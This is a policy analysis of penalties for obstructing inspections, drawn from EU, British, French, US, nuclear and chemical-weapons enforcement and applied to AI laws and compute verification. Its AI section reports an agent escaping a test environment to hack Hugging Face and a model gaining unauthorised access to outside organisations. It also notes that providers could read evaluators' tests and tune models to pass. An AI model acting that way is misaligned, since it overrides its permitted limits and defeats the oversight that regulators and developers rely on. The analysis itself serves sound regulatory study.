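The three companies had shared information about their dealings with Unilever, the world's largest buyer of consumer fragrances. According to EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026), they told each other about price increases, negotiating tactics and a possible energy surcharge. They also signalled how they would respond when Unilever asked for more openness about ingredients and costs, and agreed not to actively recruit each other's staff on the Unilever account. Givaudan and IFF also exchanged information about their wider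 fragrance businesses, and from November 2021 senior employees of both took part directly.

The Commission fined Givaudan €252.4 million, Firmenich €137.7 million and IFF €81.9 million. It based the fines on the companies' annualised European sales of the products concerned and on the gravity, duration and geographic scope of the conduct, according to Salvador (2026) in *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million over exchanges of pricing information*.

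IFF's cartel fine is about five times its obstruction fine. At those amounts, and assuming the Commission was certain to punish obstruction, obstructing would have paid if it had lowered the chance of the cartel being proved by more than 19 percentage points. But both fines include discounts that a company planning to fight would not expect. The Brussels Times' *Commission fines perfume giants €471.9 million for price-fixing* (2026) reports that the three companies received leniency discounts of between 20% and 50%, and another 10% for settling. If IFF's two discounts were added together, its cartel fine would have been between €117 million and €205 million without them. With the undiscounted obstruction fine of €31.8 million, the threshold becomes 16 to 27 points.

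These figures are higher than the 10 points at the legal maximums because IFF's cartel fine was only about 0.8% of its turnover. Deleting evidence was probably not worth the risk for IFF, especially since the inspectors had the tools to find and restore it.

The two discounts for cooperation saved IFF at least €35 million and perhaps as much as €123 million, far more than the obstruction fine. All three companies applied for leniency after the inspections, and the Commission evidently did not treat the deleted messages as a reason to refuse IFF. Under the Commission's 2006 leniency rules, a company must not have destroyed evidence while contemplating its application, but the IFF employee deleted the messages when he heard about the inspection. Losing leniency would be a much heavier penalty for obstruction than the fine, but IFF's experience suggests that a company can avoid it by owning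 up quickly.

The Commission's fine was also only part of what IFF had to pay. Premium Beauty News' *Competition* reports that the British authority fined IFF £24.6 million (about €29 million) on the same day. In the United States, IFF agreed to pay three groups of claimants a combined $44 million (roughly €40 million), according to Cosmetics Business' *DSM-Firmenich agrees to $33 million settlement following alleged price fixing*. Together with the Commission's fine, that makes about €150 million, before any claims by customers in Europe. Settling a claim does not mean admitting it, and *Symrise eyes closure of EU investigation* (Crofts and Hirst, 2026) reports that the US authorities dropped their own investigation in February 2026. Still, a company that expects claims and fines in several countries has more to gain from deleting evidence in one of them.

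### What does research on deterrence show?

A fair amount of research examines what deters cartels, but apparently no research isolates the effect of obstruction fines. The Commission has imposed so few of these fines over two decades that a statistical study would have very little data. The research on cartels does help estimate some of the quantities in the inequality.

Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) estimated that American price-fixing conspiracies had a 13% to 17% chance, at most, of being caught in a given year, based on the start and end dates of 184 that were prosecuted between 1961 and 1988. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal (2008) applied the same method to the cartels that the Commission had punished since 1969 and found a chance of about 13% a year. Both estimates come only from cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so the chance for all cartels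 may well be lower.

These low percentages matter when a company decides whether to join a cartel. Once inspectors arrive, the chance of proof is presumably much higher than 13%, so the company has more to gain by reducing it. A company that rationally did not fear an inspection may therefore have a strong motive to obstruct one.

Luca Aguzzoni, Gregor Langus and Massimo Motta (2013) compared share price movements around the dates of EU antitrust investigations between 1979 and 2009 with the movements they would otherwise have expected. A surprise inspection lowered a company's share price by 2.89% on average, and a decision finding an infringement lowered it by 3.57%. Fines explained at most 8.9% of the total loss in value, and they suspected that most of the rest came from the loss of illegal profits.

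For a company worth €10 billion, a fall of 3.57% is €357 million. If obstruction could prevent the infringement decision, shareholders might save much more than the fine. But obstruction probably could not preserve the cartel's profits, at least where the cartel ends when the inspectors arrive, as the fragrance cartel did. The study therefore suggests that S is larger than the official fine, but does not show how much of the difference a company could keep by hiding evidence.

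The evidence for leniency is stronger. Nathan Miller (2009) counted the cartels that the US Department of Justice discovered between 1985 and 2005, before and after it made leniency much more generous in 1993. Discoveries rose around the time of the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the authorities first caught more of the existing cartels and companies then formed fewer new ones. Miller estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that the rate of cartel formation fell by about as much. Other parts of American enforcement also changed during the 1990s, so the leniency programme may not explain the whole effect.

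Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2015) tested cartel deterrence in a laboratory. Participants played competing firms and could form cartels. When the first to report a cartel got immunity, high fines deterred cartels strongly even if the chance of outside detection was zero, apparently because participants feared that their partners would report them. Without immunity, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most. If real companies behave similarly, high fines work well against secrets that several companies share. But a company that obstructs an inspection often shares its secret with nobody outside, so the results without immunity are the better comparison, and in that case the low chance of detection seriously weakens deterrence.

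Businesspeople don't seem to rank fines first either. In a 2007 Deloitte survey for the British competition authority, companies ranked fines fourth out of five deterrents to breaking competition law, behind penalties for individuals and bad publicity. Respondents may not know what would influence them, but the ranking fits the IFF case, where the person who deleted the messages would not have had to pay the fine.

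### Why are there so few cases?

The Commission has fined only a handful of companies for obstructing inspections since 2004, either because nearly all companies comply or because inspectors miss most obstruction. We can't tell which from the number of fines, because it depends on both how often companies obstruct and how often inspectors notice. Suppose inspectors visit 400 companies and the Commission punishes four. Then 1% of the companies obstructed if it caught every case, and 20% did if it caught one in twenty. Fines would also understate obstruction most when detection is rare, which is when companies have the most reason to obstruct. The punished cases are probably not typical either, because each left evidence where inspectors were already looking.

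The Commission could use cartel cases to estimate how much obstruction its inspectors miss. A message between two competitors should exist on two phones, so when one company hands over its messages to get leniency, the Commission can check whether the other company still has its copies. Checking this systematically across many cases would show how often messages disappear without anyone noticing during the inspection. The Commission would then have to work out which messages disappeared after the inspectors arrived, since an employee who deleted a chat a year earlier had not obstructed an inspection.

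## How do other inspection regimes punish refusal?

Under EU competition law, the only penalties for obstructing a Commission inspection are financial, and they fall on the company. The IFF employee who deleted his messages may have risked his job, but the Commission could not fine or imprison him. British and American prosecutors can seek a prison sentence for destroying evidence, and a nuclear company in the EU can temporarily lose control of its plant.

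### Britain gives up its £30,000 limit

Until the end of 2024, section 40A of the *Competition Act 1998* let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, fine companies that defied it up to £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day they continued. In March 2019 the CMA fined the European subsidiary of the guitar maker Fender £25,000 because a senior executive had hidden ten notebooks during a search. Ten months later it fined the same company £4.5 million for keeping retailers from discounting its guitars. Even if the CMA had been certain to find the notebooks and charge the full £30,000, hiding them would have reduced the company's expected fines if it lowered the chance of the larger fine by more than 0.7 percentage points.

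The flat limit was even weaker against bigger companies. *DMCC Bill in focus part six*, a note on the reform by the law firm TLT, cites BMW and the supermarket chain Asda, whose fixed penalties for withholding information were capped at £30,000. BMW's revenue in 2022 was about €142.6 billion, so it took in £30,000 roughly every eight seconds.

In January 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the £30,000 limit on one-off fines for companies with 1% of worldwide turnover, and the daily limit with 5% of daily turnover. The Commission's fines have the same ceilings. For a company of BMW's size, the maximum one-off fine rose to more than £1 billion. For an individual, it is still £30,000.

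The CMA first used its new powers under the Act in December 2025, when it fined the car park operator Euro Car Parks £473,000.50 for not answering a request for information, according to the law firm TLT's *CMA's First Use of New Fining Powers Under DMCCA* (2026). The request concerned consumer protection, and the law firm Blake Morgan's *First consumer law procedural penalty issued by CMA* (2026) says the CMA had not yet opened an investigation into the company. The fine was almost 16 times what Asda paid. But Euro Car Parks had ignored letters, so the case gives little idea of how large a fine a company would face today for hiding notebooks during a search.

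### Brenntag's €30 million refusal

France had turnover-based fines for obstruction well before Britain. In December 2017 its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, used this power for the first time, fining the German chemicals distributor Brenntag €30 million, according to the authority's *Chemical products sector* (2017). Brenntag had refused to answer written questions, and this case did not involve an inspection either.

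Competitors had complained about Brenntag from 2003. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 21 novembre 2024* (2024), the appeal court's judgment on the fine, describes two requests for information that the investigators sent in October 2015. Brenntag replied that some of the data did not exist in its IT systems and that nobody could reconstruct 14 years of it by hand. The investigators offered to help, but Brenntag declined and disputed whether they needed the data. It had reconstructed some sales figures for 2011 to 2013 but refused to explain its method, so the investigators could not check them.

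Brenntag's fine was 0.3% of the group's 2015 turnover of €10.3 billion, and the maximum was €103 million. Brenntag complained that its fine was 300 times the one the Autorité had imposed on the food company Fleury Michon for withholding information, and about 30 times the one imposed on Akka Technologies, an engineering group, for breaking a seal and tampering with email. It also said that no earlier fine had exceeded 0.067% of the group's turnover. The court replied that each fine depends on its own circumstances. It also refused to reduce the fine on the grounds of novelty, and held that a deliberate, final refusal is no less serious than breaking a seal, even if the company deceives nobody.

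The Autorité had reasoned that a company should not be able to conclude that obstruction benefits it, and the court adopted this reasoning. That is the right aim, but Brenntag's case was an easy one for deterrence because an open refusal to answer is certain to be noticed. The fine would have to be higher to deter a secret deletion equally well.

In *Décision 25-D-09 du 04 décembre 2025* (2025), the Autorité closed a case over complaints that Brenntag had abused a dominant position, without finding an infringement. This appears to be the investigation that Brenntag obstructed, since two of the complainants, Gaches Chimie and Solvadis, had tried to join the court case over the obstruction fine. According to La Lettre CDC's *Visites et saisies* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, Brenntag was dominant, with 45.9% of the market, but its internal data showed that its prices had covered the relevant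 costs over the period as a whole. Its exclusive contracts with suppliers also covered too little of the market to be abusive.

Brenntag may have been innocent of the abuse, in which case it paid a €30 million fine for withholding data it had no reason to hide. Or the missing data may have made an abuse harder to prove. The outcome is consistent with either explanation, as it was when the Commission closed its investigation of Suez.

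#### Why the Constitutional Council objected

Akka challenged the French provision on constitutional grounds, with Brenntag's support. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2021-892 QPC du 26 mars 2021* (2021) rejected most of their arguments. The companies argued that "obstruction" was too vague, but the Conseil interpreted it as any hindrance attributable to the company, whether intentional or negligent. They also objected to the size of the possible fine. The Conseil replied that 1% was only a maximum and that the Autorité had to set each fine according to the gravity of the offence.

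Akka won because a company could be punished twice for the same obstruction. A separate article of the French Commercial Code made it a crime to oppose the Autorité's officials, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €300,000 fine for an individual, or a €1.5 million fine for a company. The French constitution lets the state prosecute the same conduct twice only under distinct sets of rules that lead to different kinds of sanction. The Council found that both provisions covered intentional obstruction by companies, protected the same public interest and led to a fine. It therefore struck down the turnover-based provision, even though a company of Brenntag's size risked €103 million under that provision and €1.5 million under the other.

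The ruling had little practical effect. Parliament had already replaced the wording that the Council struck down, and in pending cases only companies that had previously faced criminal proceedings for obstruction could rely on the ruling. Brenntag's fine remained in place, and the Autorité still imposes such fines. The prison offence in *Article L450-9 of the French Commercial code* applies to "a natural person", not a company. This wording largely avoids the overlap, because the company pays a fine based on its turnover and only the individual risks prison.

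### Prison for the person who destroys the evidence

Britain punishes destroying or concealing evidence of a suspected criminal cartel with up to five years in prison, under section 201 of the Enterprise Act 2002. The offence applies if the person knew or suspected that an investigation was likely, unless they prove that they did not intend to conceal the facts. In an ordinary competition investigation, which can lead only to fines for the company, the maximum is two years for intentionally or recklessly destroying a document that the authority has demanded. American federal law allows up to 20 years for destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation.

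| Sanction | Maximum for the cartel | Maximum for hiding the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine on a company | 10% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
| British fine on a company | 10% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
| British prison sentence, criminal cartel | 5 years | 5 years |
| American prison sentence | 10 years | 20 years |

An American executive who shreds evidence of price-fixing risks a sentence twice as long as the one for price-fixing. In theory, that removes most of the incentive to shred documents, unless the executive is confident they won't be caught.

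Actual sentences are much shorter than the maximums. In February 2010 Kazuaki Fujitani, an executive at the Japanese car parts maker Denso, learned that the FBI was searching the company's American subsidiary and deleted emails and files about Denso's contacts with a competitor. The IFF employee did almost exactly the same thing 13 years later. In 2014 Fujitani agreed to plead guilty and serve a year and a day in an American prison. In Britain, Richard Kingston, a former managing director at the construction consultancy Sweett Group, was sentenced to 12 months in 2016 for disposing of two mobile phones during a bribery investigation. Prosecutors used a different statute against him, one that applies to serious fraud investigations.

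Employees have to serve a prison sentence themselves, so even a short one, such as a year, probably deters them more than a fine that their employer pays, such as the Commission's fine on IFF.

The drawback is that a prosecutor has to prove much more than the Commission does, because a criminal case requires identifying the culprit, showing what that person knew or intended, and convincing a court beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not have charged an individual over E.ON's seal, because nobody knew who had touched it. The Suez employee could have said the breach was an accident, and the head of IT in Prague had only failed to pass on an instruction. Only the IFF employee and perhaps the EPH director, who had his own email diverted, seem plausible defendants. If prison were the only sanction, at least two of the Commission's four cases would probably have gone unpunished.

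Prosecutors may also convict junior staff instead of the managers behind the obstruction, because it is fairly easy to prove who shredded a document but much harder to prove that a manager hinted that it should be destroyed. The trial of Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British manufacturer Morgan Crucible, shows that convicting a top executive is possible but difficult. Britain refused to extradite him to the United States for price-fixing, because that had not been a crime in Britain at the time, but did extradite him for obstruction. In 2010 an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct the investigation and acquitted him on two other counts of tampering with witnesses and evidence. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

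It isn't always the junior staff who misbehave, though. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-08 du 24 septembre 2024* (2024) gives a timeline of an inspection at the Paris offices of Loste, a producer of ham and sausages, on 16 November 2023:

- At about 9.40 an assistant phoned the head of the group to tell him that inspectors had arrived, and he came to his office a few minutes later.
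- At 10.15 he took a call from the industry's trade association, which other inspectors were searching, and claimed to be in the United Kingdom.
- At 10.30 he left the building with his phone and tablet.
- At 10.45 the group's legal director told the inspectors that he was not there and that she had not seen him all morning. His assistant told them that he had been there and had left.
- At 11.00 the legal director said she had caught sight of him, and at 11.15 she admitted telling him about the inspection.
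- At noon he came back and handed over the phone and tablet.

The Autorité fined the companies €900,000. The seniority of the two people who had lied counted against the companies. The most junior person involved told the truth. If she had faced prison for a wrong answer, she might sensibly have refused to speak until she had a lawyer. Fear of a criminal trial might also have made IFF's staff less willing to help restore the deleted messages.

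Fines and prison sentences therefore work better together than either does alone. Fining the company covers negligence and offences that nobody can trace to an individual, so prosecutors can concentrate on people who deliberately destroy evidence. The French Constitutional Council objected only to overlapping penalties for the same company, so fining companies and imprisoning individuals should also survive a challenge like Akka's.

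### Taking over a nuclear plant

A conviction for obstruction can stop a business from operating. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. A firm with such a conviction could not audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and Andersen gave up that work within months. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained. The Court found that the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

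The European Commission has had similar but more controlled powers since 1958 under the Euratom Treaty, which governs civil nuclear energy in the EU. Its inspectors check that companies do not divert uranium or plutonium from their declared uses. Article 81 gives them access at all times to places, data and people dealing with these materials. If a company resists, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order to carry out the inspection by force, and the President must decide within three days. If that delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

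Article 83 lists four sanctions for companies that break the rules on nuclear safeguards, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- outside administration for up to four months, by a person or board that the Commission and the member state choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear materials.

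The sanctions in the Euratom Treaty do not include fines. The Commission can threaten to remove a company's nuclear materials because, under Article 86, the Euratom Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that companies in the EU use. Removing them could close a fuel plant, which cannot make fuel without uranium.

The Commission used the third sanction, outside administration, in August 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. The company had accidentally shipped enriched uranium to the United States. This was serious because safeguards depend on each operator knowing where its material is, and the company had lost track of some of it. Advanced Nuclear Fuels challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed its case in January 1993.

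The company had not turned inspectors away, so the case does not show how the Commission would respond to a refusal. But administration seems well suited to dealing with refusal. An administrator inside the company can open the records that managers were withholding and repair the controls that failed, whereas a fine leaves the same managers in charge of the records. Administration is also harder to write off as a business expense. Four months might be too short to find everything in a large company, and the administrator would still need help from staff who know the systems.

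Withdrawing the materials is a much bigger threat, and the Commission does not appear to have done this to a company for breaking safeguards. It would hurt the power stations that depend on a fuel plant as well as the plant's owners, so a company may reasonably doubt that the Commission would go that far. The list of sanctions is more credible because it includes milder ones. In 2006, the Commission only warned the operator of the British nuclear site at Sellafield about shortcomings in its accounting for nuclear material.

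A company can also gain time by appealing, because an appeal automatically suspends any of these sanctions unless the Court of Justice orders immediate enforcement. In competition cases, by contrast, an appeal does not by itself suspend the Commission's decision.

### A treaty enforced by national penalties

The Euratom Treaty is unusual in letting an international body punish companies directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds only states, though its inspectors also visit private chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which employs the inspectors, cannot fine a company that refuses them entry. Each member state has to pass its own laws against refusal. An international agreement on AI would probably need similar laws, since private companies run most of the systems it would cover.

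In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 forbids anyone to wilfully refuse, disrupt, delay or impede an inspection. The civil penalty was originally up to $25,000 per violation, and each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. Inflation adjustments have nearly doubled that amount. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule can also go to prison for up to a year.

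A company that refused American inspectors for a year would owe about $18 million at $50,000 a day. The Commission's daily penalties for resisting a competition inspection could reach about €500 million over the same period for the invented company with €10 billion in turnover. The American penalty is therefore large enough to persuade the owner of a small chemical plant to admit inspectors, but a large company could afford to pay it. There seems to be no published case of an American company paying it, so nobody knows how it would work in practice.

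The prison sentence has a similar weakness. In the United States, making chemical weapons is punishable by imprisonment for any number of years, but refusing an inspection is punishable by at most one year. Someone with chemical weapons to hide would be better off refusing the inspection, if refusal were the only charge they faced. Prosecutors could add the general offence of destroying evidence, but only if the person had also concealed or destroyed something.

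Besides imposing these penalties, the Act lets the government ask a judge for a warrant if the owner does not consent to an inspection. The treaty's inspectors can then enter with official backing, so refusal may delay them by only a few days. A company might still be able to move the chemicals they are looking for in that time.

None of this helps if the government does not want the inspection. The Act allows the President to refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. In that case the inspectors cannot enter, and the company has committed no offence.

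## What do AI laws impose on developers that withhold information or access?

The EU's AI Act sets a higher maximum fine for withholding information than EU competition law does. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing to hand over documents or give access to the model for testing. But it can enter the provider's offices only when it is investigating certain products built on the model. The American states with comparable laws rely mostly on what developers choose to write down, and California's largest fine is $1 million per violation.

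### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines. Lawyers can answer for a provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

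Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives, and it may appoint outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

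An evaluator with only API access sees only the model's answers, so the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission ask for much more. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

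The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could read the tests as they came in, work out what the Commission suspected and perhaps adjust the model to pass.

This is deep access, but all of it goes through the provider. The evaluators have to know that a model exists before they can ask for it, and they need a way to check that the weights they receive belong to that model, which access to the hosting infrastructure would help with. Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission arrive unannounced, question staff on the spot or seal a server room. It therefore depends on the provider for the kind of basic information about IT systems that it accuses Temu of withholding in Dublin.

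### When can inspectors come in?

The AI Act's rules on access changed in July 2026, but only for some products. The Act distinguishes between an AI system, which is the product people use, and the model it runs on. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on one of OpenAI's models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, a new Article 75a lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and documents.

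These powers, and the roles of national judges and the police, are nearly the same as under Regulation 1/2003. The AI Office can also inspect remotely and order a company to retain data, two powers that the Commission is still trying to get for competition cases. The AI Office must notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, which would warn it of a possible inspection, but the Office may use its inspection powers before then.

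So the Commission could enter OpenAI's office in Dublin to investigate ChatGPT, but not to check whether the company has properly assessed the risks of the underlying model. Inspectors who came about the product and found evidence about the model might still be able to use it, because under Article 75a the AI Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are in the same regulation. However, inspectors have to state the subject of the inspection, and a court could well object if the product had only been a pretext.

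The power also covers only premises "located in the Union", so inspectors could not use it to enter a data centre in Texas. They also need to suspect a breach of a rule that already applies, and most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, start only in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an inspection would mostly concern prohibited practices or a failure to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which have little to do with what a developer is training.

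### One ceiling for the breach and for hiding it

Article 101 sets the fine for model providers at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can impose it if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for such providers;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
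- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. The fixed sum of €15 million exceeds 3% only when turnover is below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate.

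Unlike in competition law, the maximum fine for hiding a breach is as high as the maximum for the breach itself, which removes the most obvious weakness of the competition rules. But the article does not specify whether a provider that breaks a rule and then hides the evidence can receive two fines of 3% or only one. If 3% is the combined limit, a provider that already expects the maximum fine for the breach does not risk a larger fine by lying about it.

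Article 101 also leaves unclear whether the Commission can impose daily penalties. It mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, and the procedural rules give them a limitation period, but the article neither authorises them nor says how large they may be. The mention looks like a drafting leftover. If so, the Commission could fine a provider for refusing access, but could not charge it for each further day of refusal.

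The Commission could still use access to the market as leverage. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, an infringement.

#### Cheaper to lie than to refuse

Article 99(5) sets a lower maximum fine for companies that mislead national authorities or the certification bodies that test high-risk products. The maximum is 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, and the higher figure applies to large companies, according to a table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The Digital Omnibus extended this maximum to companies that give the AI Office false answers about the systems it supervises.

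The $20 billion developer would risk a fine of $600 million for a misleading answer about its model but $200 million for a misleading answer about the chatbot built on it, even though the AI Office might ask both questions in the same week. Under the new Article 75c, the 3% ceiling applies to failing to comply with a decision or measure under the inspection powers. A company that turned inspectors away from its chatbot business would therefore risk three times as much as a company that let them in and misled them.

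The amending regulation is inconsistent about this. It requires inspectors to inform the company of the 1% fines in Article 99(5) but does not mention the higher, 3% fine for defying the inspectors. A company facing the higher fine could therefore object that it had not been warned.

For these systems, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an inspection or answer questions correctly. For the developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day.

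#### Beside the other EU laws

The EU has copied the 1% ceiling from competition law into several newer laws. The Digital Services Act covers harmful and illegal content on very large platforms, and the Digital Markets Act covers the market power of "gatekeepers" such as Apple and Google. Both allow inspections and punish companies that refuse them.

| Law | Ceiling for withholding or misleading | Same ceiling for a developer with $20 billion in revenue | Ceiling for the main breach |
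|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 1/2003 (competition) | 1% | $200 million | 10% |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | 1% | $200 million | 10%, for defying a remedy or breaking a commitment |
| Digital Services Act | 1% | $200 million | 6% |
| Digital Markets Act | 1% | $200 million | 10%, or 20% for a repeat |
| AI Act, systems: false information | 1% or €7.5 million | $200 million | 3%, or 7% for prohibited practices |
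| AI Act, systems: defying an inspection measure | 3% or €15 million | $600 million | 3%, or 7% for prohibited practices |
| AI Act, models: false information, or refusing information or access | 3% or €15 million | $600 million | 3% |

The rule for AI models has the highest maximum fine for non-cooperation, tied only with the inspection rule for AI systems, and the lowest maximum fine for the main breach.

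The procedure largely follows that of competition cases, but the Commission has five years to act instead of three, or up to ten if formal steps restart the limitation period. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

### Four months of questions

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

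Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". They went to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Article 91 doesn't treat simple requests differently from others, so a model provider has to supply the information, and failure to comply with any request made under Article 91 is punishable under Article 101. The title could mislead a competition lawyer, because in competition cases, and under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request as long as it doesn't answer falsely.

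The first hard cases came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies information requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

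Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But if the companies are right that the exclusion applies, a developer could decline to answer questions about a model it had trained but never released, the kind of model outsiders would find hardest to learn about.

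In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nobody had yet paid a fine under Article 101.

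This slow escalation is deliberate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. This approach is sensible for a regulator with a lot to learn about the technology, and it gets answers faster than litigation would. But it also gives a dishonest provider months of notice about what interests the Commission, whereas in a cartel case inspectors would arrive before the Commission asked questions.

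The requests also produce only what companies say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a provider has used. Without such checks, the 3% fine for a false answer applies mainly when somebody else exposes the falsehood. The AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers, which may help.

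### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

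California requires a large developer to send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, whether or not it has released them. The EU does not clearly require such summaries.

SB 53 does not, however, give any official the right to enter a laboratory or test a model, so it has no penalty for refusing such access. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The state's Attorney General could try to subpoena that version under general investigative powers.

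California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance. The law excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of annual sales. California would have to prove at least 600 violations to reach the $600 million that the Commission could impose for one.

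New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows the Californian model. Developers get only 72 hours to report a safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them and that registration has already opened. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated both down. Even $30 million would have been only 0.15% of revenue for the developer with $20 billion in revenue, close to the share that E.ON paid for its broken seal.

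Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Unlike inspectors, annual auditors come when the developer expects them, so it can prepare. But they also return every year and can compare one year's records with the last, so a developer that hid a training run would have to keep its story consistent, perhaps in front of a different team each time. How much the auditors find will depend on whether they can see the computing records or only the developer's summary.

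## Would turnover-based fines deter firms from evading AI verification?

Researchers have proposed ways for outsiders to check a developer's computing directly instead of relying on the developer's own summary, but they have written far more about detecting evasion than about punishing it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements but does not cover penalties or legal obstacles. The comparison with EU obstruction fines and the calculations below are therefore extrapolations from the competition cases. Penalties that someone has proposed appear under the proposer's name.

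### How outsiders could check the computing

One check works like an audit of accounts, with computing in place of money. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe its main parts:

1. The developer or its cloud provider declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it ran on them, including the code, the data and the resulting models.
2. Meters record how much electricity the chips use, and the inspectors estimate from this how many operations the chips performed.
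3. The inspectors add up the declared work. If the total is too low, the chips did something that the developer did not declare.
4. To check that the declared work is genuine, the inspectors repeat samples of it on a small cluster that both sides have secured. Little more than a pass or a fail leaves that cluster, so the developer's code and model stay secret.

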